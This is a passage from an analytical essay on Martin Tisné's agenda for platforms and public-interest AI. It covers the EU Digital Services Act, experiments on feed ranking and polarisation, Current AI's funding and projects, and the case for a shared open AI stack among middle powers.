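The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, in December 2020, ten months before Haugen went public, so her campaign cannot have started it. On 8 November 2021, Walt's *Create a game changer for the world* reported on her appeal to European lawmakers to rein in the companies. Negotiators agreed the final text on 23 April 2022 after 16 hours of talks, according to HIIG's *Cards on the table* (2026). The act came fully into force on 17 February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Haugen may have strengthened lawmakers' resolve, but nobody can say by how much.

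AlgorithmWatch's *A guide to the Digital Services Act* explains that the law aims to make platforms do more about illegal content and "other societal risks". The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess whether their systems endanger elections or public debate, reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit each year. They must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

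The risk assessments resemble the algorithmic impact assessments Tisné had proposed, and they cover effects on society as well as on users. But each company assesses itself and can still choose watch time as its goal. The option to refuse profiling has the same weakness Tisné saw in consent, because it does nothing for the poll worker, who never used the feed.

The EU dealt with political advertising in a separate law. Meyer (2021), in *Europe responds to Frances Haugen's Facebook revelations*, described the Commission's proposal for notices on political advertisements, which was similar to what Scott had asked for in 2018. Meyer suggested that Facebook and Google might find such advertising too much trouble. Both companies stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in October 2025, when the rules took full effect. People there now see fewer paid messages from parties, so the ranking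 of unpaid posts matters more.

France already had a stricter law, which bans political advertising for six months before an election. The French monitoring group Check First (2022), with support from Reset and Luminate, collected online advertisements that mentioned candidates, parties or campaign themes in 2022. It concluded that advertisements from several parties came close to the limits of the electoral code.

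### What recommendations change

The best evidence on Tisné's YouTube example gives it only limited support. Chen, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 American adults in 2020 (*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, 2023). Most views of extremist channels came from a small group of people who typically already held hostile views about women or racial minorities. They often reached the channels through subscriptions or links on other websites. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who weren't already watching similar ones. The study began after YouTube's 2019 changes, so Tufekci may still have been right about the earlier system.

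Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025) later tested how slanted video recommendations affect opinions in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, some received balanced suggestions and others received suggestions that leaned to one side. The slanted suggestions affected what people chose to watch, but the researchers found no consistent effect on their policy views. Because the sessions were short, the experiments cannot rule out an effect that builds up over years.

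Experiments on live social networks lasted longer and produced mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 American election. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, whereas critics of ranking might have expected less. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Critics of the study later pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so its usual ranking may have shown less misinformation than it normally would.

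On X, formerly Twitter, ranking did affect opinions. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news organisations. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered while it was on. This may also explain the result on Facebook, where users had seen ranked feeds for years before the ranking was removed.

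Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that reordering posts in a feed can change how people feel about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that moved posts expressing contempt for opponents or for democratic rules up or down the feed. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. This is a small effect, though the experiment was also short.

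These experiments support a narrower claim than Tisné's. Ranking changes what people see, and it can also change opinions or hostility, depending on the platform and which posts it favours. None of the experiments tested whether ranking strengthens populist regimes, and all took place in the United States.

Experiments that compare users who have different feeds also miss the harm that concerned Tisné most, which is damage that everybody shares. If a false claim leads to threats against poll workers or changes who wins an election, the consequences affect both groups of users, as well as people who use no platform at all, so comparing the groups cannot detect the damage.

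Evidence about whole societies is less conclusive. The International Observatory on Information and Democracy, which reviews research for governments and civil society, found in *Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy* (2025) that scholars still disagree about how far disinformation and social media cause polarisation. Much of the research comes from the global north. Limited access to company data is another obstacle. Tech Policy Press' *What is social media doing to democracy?* (2025) says that nobody outside the companies clearly understands how the platforms work. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some of this data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

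The French monitoring group, which Luminate helped to fund, found that attempts to manipulate the 2022 elections had limited effects. It offered several hypotheses to explain this. The war in Ukraine had diverted Russian propagandists, platforms had removed two Russian state outlets, and official pressure may have made platforms more careful. France also has no remote voting, which leaves less room for claims of fraud, and its traditional media still strongly influence what people discuss. These hypotheses are a useful corrective to Tisné's emphasis on algorithms, because the same feed may do less damage where people trust the vote count and hear about it from the same broadcasters.

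Generative AI adds a different problem, because software can now write political messages as well as rank them. Democracy Reporting International (2025) treats deliberate disinformation and misleading chatbot answers as separate risks in European elections. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also made the models' claims less accurate. This result is close to what Tisné meant by optimised harm, although participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and voters may be less willing to during a real campaign.

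## Public-interest AI and who controls the technology

Luminate's campaigns tried to change how existing platforms behave. From 2025, Tisné was also raising money for alternatives to the technology large companies sell.

In his signed statement as France's envoy to the Paris summit, Tisné wrote that AI models can affect how many women find work, which treatments researchers discover and how equal people's opportunities are, so society "must remain in control". Public-interest AI, in this sense, means AI built and governed to serve shared public needs, with the public keeping some control over it. He didn't say who would exercise that control on the public's behalf.

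A government can use AI without giving the public any control over it. If a tax office buys a fraud-detection system that only the vendor can inspect, people flagged by the system can't find out why, even if they vote out the minister. The Open Government Partnership's *Building Accountable Artificial Intelligence in Government* warns that opaque systems may become embedded in the state in a way that is "almost impossible to unwind".

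Open-source AI is AI that anyone may inspect, change and share. This openness doesn't guarantee a public purpose, since a casino can use the technology as freely as a hospital can. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has disputed the term itself, arguing on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that "open source" cannot meaningfully apply to AI systems.

Other projects use AI to help people take part in politics. The Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort*, a funding programme, invites proposals for tools that help polarised citizens reach consensus or bring public input into government. Such a tool may still run on a private company's model, which the company can change without asking the citizens who rely on the tool.

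### A public voice in regulation

According to the Paris Peace Forum's biography of Tisné, the AI Collaborative set out to give the public a voice in AI regulation. It is unclear what it has done to achieve this. The organisation is a founding partner of Current AI and of ROOST, a non-profit that makes online safety software, but neither gives citizens a formal say over any law.

The Paris summit did involve some public participation. Organisers ran an online consultation, described in *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), to gather proposals from citizens and civil society. More than 200 people joined a contact group on public-interest AI, the part of the summit that Tisné led. At the summit, the French organisation Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab started a coalition to connect citizens' deliberations with decisions about AI,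 according to Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives*.

None of this meets the standard Tisné set in 2020, when he asked for participation that was "empowered and not merely consultative". The coalition comes closest, since it wants deliberation to feed into decisions, but no government has to follow its advice.

### Current AI's money and first projects

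Current AI began with $400 million in commitments and, as Fortune (2025) reported, a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Its launch release lists three areas of work:

- **Data:** wider access to locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education.
- **Openness:** open standards and tools.
- **Accountability:** transparency, auditing and public engagement.

In July 2026 The Next Web put total commitments to Current AI at just over $400 million, including €100 million from France. Current AI therefore seems to have raised little in its first 17 months beyond what it announced at the start.

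Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants to build a "public option" for AI that is free to everyone, like the World Wide Web. The first grants, in June 2026, came to $3.2 million, less than 1% of the commitments. When asked whether so little money could make a difference, Bdeir replied that "scale is not always the measure". The grants went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools for auditing AI, and offline software that keeps Indigenous communities' data inside their territory.

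Current AI also worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. It has agreed to develop open technology with the Japanese company Sakana AI, both for Japanese and for communities that large models serve poorly.

The project closest to Tisné's earlier concerns is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that ten organisations assembled in seven weeks. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, it doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to stay as long as possible. It shows them how much time and energy they have used, and lets them delete all their data with one click. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* has since introduced a second version. Alpha Chat's design addresses what Tisné called optimised harm, because the designers rejected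 the goal of holding people's attention. But it only helps people who choose Alpha Chat over the products they already use.

### The argument for a shared stack

Tisné explained the thinking behind this work in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI*, the essay the Groupe d'études géopolitiques published in February 2026. It starts from the AI stack, the layers needed to run AI. If Nigeria's health ministry wanted an assistant to answer nurses' questions in Hausa, for example, it would need chips and data centres (infrastructure), a language model, medical texts and Hausa recordings (data), and an app for the nurses (the application).

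Tisné's first premise is that only the United States and China could try to own all of this technology, because the chips, expertise and energy cost too much for any other country. He also thinks other countries should not want to own it all.

The second premise is that closed systems make a country depend on a few actors. If the ministry rents a closed model, its owner can raise the price, retire the version the nurses know or stop serving Nigeria.

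Tisné argues that openness makes a country more resilient. The ministry could download an open model, adapt it to Hausa and keep its own copy. Most governments use "AI sovereignty" to mean control over the AI they depend on, but Tisné uses it to mean resilience, which a country gains by pooling some parts of the stack with others and keeping its own where it can.

He concludes that "middle powers", meaning countries other than the two giants, should build an open stack together and adapt it to their own needs. Each government would decide which parts it must develop at home, which it can safely buy abroad and which should be open to everyone. He cites open banking in Britain as an example of the state opening up a market. He would spend more on trusted data and on open-source software, much of which depends on unpaid volunteers.

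The third premise is true of only some layers. A downloaded model still needs chips, and if the ministry runs its copy on an American company's servers, the company or the US government can cut it off. Openness therefore mainly protects the model and the software around it. Tisné accepts that some foreign dependence may be "temporarily inevitable".

International cooperation on AI is also politically harder than Tisné suggests. He writes that France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco have more in common with one another on AI than with the United States or China. But France has its own AI company, Mistral, which may prefer to sell its products to Nigeria rather than share them. Tisné calls for "new forms of international cooperation" without explaining how the members would divide the costs or settle disputes.

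### Breast cancer and trusted data

Tisné thinks governments focus too much on data centres and too little on the data that goes into them. Chip performance for the same price has roughly doubled every two years, he writes, while methods for sharing personal data safely have barely advanced.

Tisné uses breast cancer as an example. AI has already improved detection, but he argues that a model that could help find a cure would need data on how patients responded to treatment, and probably their genetic data too. Patients will share this data only if they trust that nobody will use it against them when they apply for insurance, a mortgage or a job. He wants investment in technical methods that separate the data from the model, and in rules that people can trust when they share data as a group.

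Federated learning, an existing method, lets hospitals train a shared model while keeping their records in-house. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting adjustments to a central server, which combines them. But the finished model may still predict which women are likely to fall ill, and an insurer that obtained it could apply it to women who never gave any data.

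Tisné described this collective data harm in 2020, and his 2026 proposal only partly deals with it. He asks for data sharing to be "trusted by those sharing it", which leaves out a patient's sister, who shares many of the patient's genes and may have refused to take part. Protecting her would require limits on what insurers and lenders may do with the model, whoever supplied the data.

In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane warns that profit-seeking companies can benefit hugely from high-quality health data while the public gains nothing or is harmed. Tisné's safeguards concern patients' privacy, and he doesn't discuss who would own a drug developed from their data or what it would cost.

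Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes one working example on a smaller scale, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Patients scattered across many hospitals would find it harder to agree on such terms than a community that already has its own institutions.

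### Whether models are becoming commodities

Tisné writes that AI models "for comparable capabilities" are well on the way to becoming commodities, products like wheat that differ little in quality between suppliers. He thinks most of the value lies in the products people build with the models. He makes an exception for the most advanced uses. If he is right, middle powers lose little by using open models.

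The gap between open and closed models in late 2026 is small enough to support Tisné for ordinary uses. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed models. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three index points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price. It judged that either kind could handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and answering a nurse's question takes only minutes.

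These comparisons are weak evidence of how well a model handles Hausa, though, because two models with similar overall scores may differ greatly in a language for which their developers had little text. That strengthens Tisné's case for investing in data, but it also means the ministry couldn't pick just any existing model.

Cybersecurity is a clearer exception. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a larger gap there, and a delay matters more when someone is attacking. A hospital that relied on open models might discover a vulnerability in its systems only after criminals with a newer model had exploited it.

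The nationality of the best open models is a bigger problem for the essay. The leading open model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models. A non-aligned group that wanted the best open model would therefore have to get it from China, one of the two powers it hoped not to depend on. The Chinese government can't recall a copy that Nigeria has downloaded, but the developer could stop publishing new versions. The model may also follow Chinese censorship when someone asks about Taiwan, which would matter more in a school than in a clinic.

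Current AI avoided this by running Alpha Chat on Apertus, a model that EPFL, the Swiss technology institute in Lausanne, developed with two other public institutions. Its developers published the training data and methods as well as the model. Most open models don't go this far. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. According to EPFL, Current AI chose Apertus for its origins, openness, governance and command of many languages. General performance isn't among these criteria, so the choice doesn't show that a fully open model can match the best Chinese ones.

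### When a government withdraws a model

Four months after Tisné's essay appeared, the American government showed how a country could lose access to a closed model. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

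This is strong evidence for Tisné's second premise. A foreign hospital or ministry that had built a service on either Anthropic model would have lost it for 19 days because of a decision its own government had no say in, while a downloaded model would have kept working.

The case fits Tisné's explanation less well. He mainly blames monopolies and contracts that lock customers in, but here a government gave the order. More competition between American companies wouldn't have helped much, because all of them must obey the same export rules.

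His claim about commodities also makes the withdrawal look less serious. If models are nearly interchangeable, a customer that loses one can switch to another within days. A government that worries about both problems has to believe that switching is slow or that the alternatives are subject to the same foreign power. Both are plausible for a hospital that has spent a year testing one model for safety. But the hospital could reduce the risk cheaply by keeping a tested open model in reserve while using a closed one every day. Tisné's argument supports such a backup at least as well as it supports building a whole shared stack.

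### Propaganda from an open model

The English text of the essay mentions neither democracy nor disinformation. Tisné had made the connection to democracy a year earlier, in a Bluesky post just before the summit opened, when he asked what people would have done differently in 2010 had they known how social media would affect democracy and society. Henri Verdier, the summit's envoy for global governance of AI, argued in the Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* (2026) that "this revolution must be democratic".

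The essay's links to Tisné's work on platforms are less direct. He wants ordinary users to have the control over their data that technology companies already give business customers, and he wants people to be able to trust how groups share data. He also praises ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools). François's *Launching ROOST* describes it as a shared collection of open-source safety tools for platforms and developers, with $28 million in initial funding. ROOST (2025) lists the AI Collaborative among its founding partners, alongside OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. Tisné doesn't mention this connection in the essay.

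Suppose a ruling party downloads an open model before an election, trains it on the party's most successful posts, and uses it to write thousands of false messages about the opposition in local languages. A company running a closed model might have noticed and closed the party's account. With an open model, further training can remove the refusals, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy. That permanence keeps the nurses' assistant running, but it also protects the propaganda operation, and better Hausa data would make both more fluent.

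A small platform that can't afford its own safety team could use ROOST's free tools to find and remove some of the messages. But ROOST's launch announcement emphasised protecting young people, which is a different task from recognising political lies. The tools also work only on platforms that choose to use them, and the party could move to private chat groups.

Keeping new models closed wouldn't solve the problem either, since the party could use one that is already public. Tisné's case for openness still holds in this example, but only if there are rules for how platforms spread the messages and penalties for breaking them. He proposed impact assessments and sanctions in 2020 but didn't return to them in the essay. Even those would fail if the ruling party controlled the regulator. The Open Government Partnership has entry conditions for governments, but Tisné proposes none for his non-aligned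 group, so the party in this example could help run the shared stack.

### Concentrated corporate power

Birhane, who spoke on the summit's panel about public-interest AI, welcomed the range of people who took part. But she thought the summit overlooked how AI was concentrating markets and corporate power, and how governments were using it for surveillance and war. She called this omission "two steps backwards".

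Her criticism is a little too strong as a description of the official documents. France warned in its plans for the summit that a few private companies were making most of the progress. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also listed avoiding market concentration among its priorities, though only in a line about helping innovation thrive.

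She objects mainly to the remedy. She argues that much of what people call public-interest AI gives the public more AI or gives companies better data, without changing who holds power. She would fund independent audits, investigative journalism, public records of government AI contracts, unions and lawsuits. She also wants people to be able to reject a system altogether.

Tisné has not replied to her by name, but his essay partly answers her. He writes that monopolies "kill innovation" and that useful AI requires breaking out of the "monopolistic orbit of technology giants". He wants to do this by giving customers an alternative. That could weaken a company's hold over a hospital choosing a chatbot, but it would do much less about the company's lobbying, military contracts or control of the chips that the alternative also needs. He doesn't call for stronger competition law in the essay.

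In practice the two overlap more than this suggests. Current AI has funded audit tools, and Birhane praises Māori language technology that follows the principle "nothing about us without us". Two of the campaigning groups she cites as models, Access Now and AI Now, received grants from the AI fund that Omidyar Network helped start in 2017.

They disagree more about who should pay. Current AI's launch release lists Google and the software company Salesforce as core partners. Bdeir told reporters that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", meaning that they don't expect a financial return. But Google competes in every layer of the stack that Current AI wants to open up, and Current AI still has to raise about $2.1 billion.
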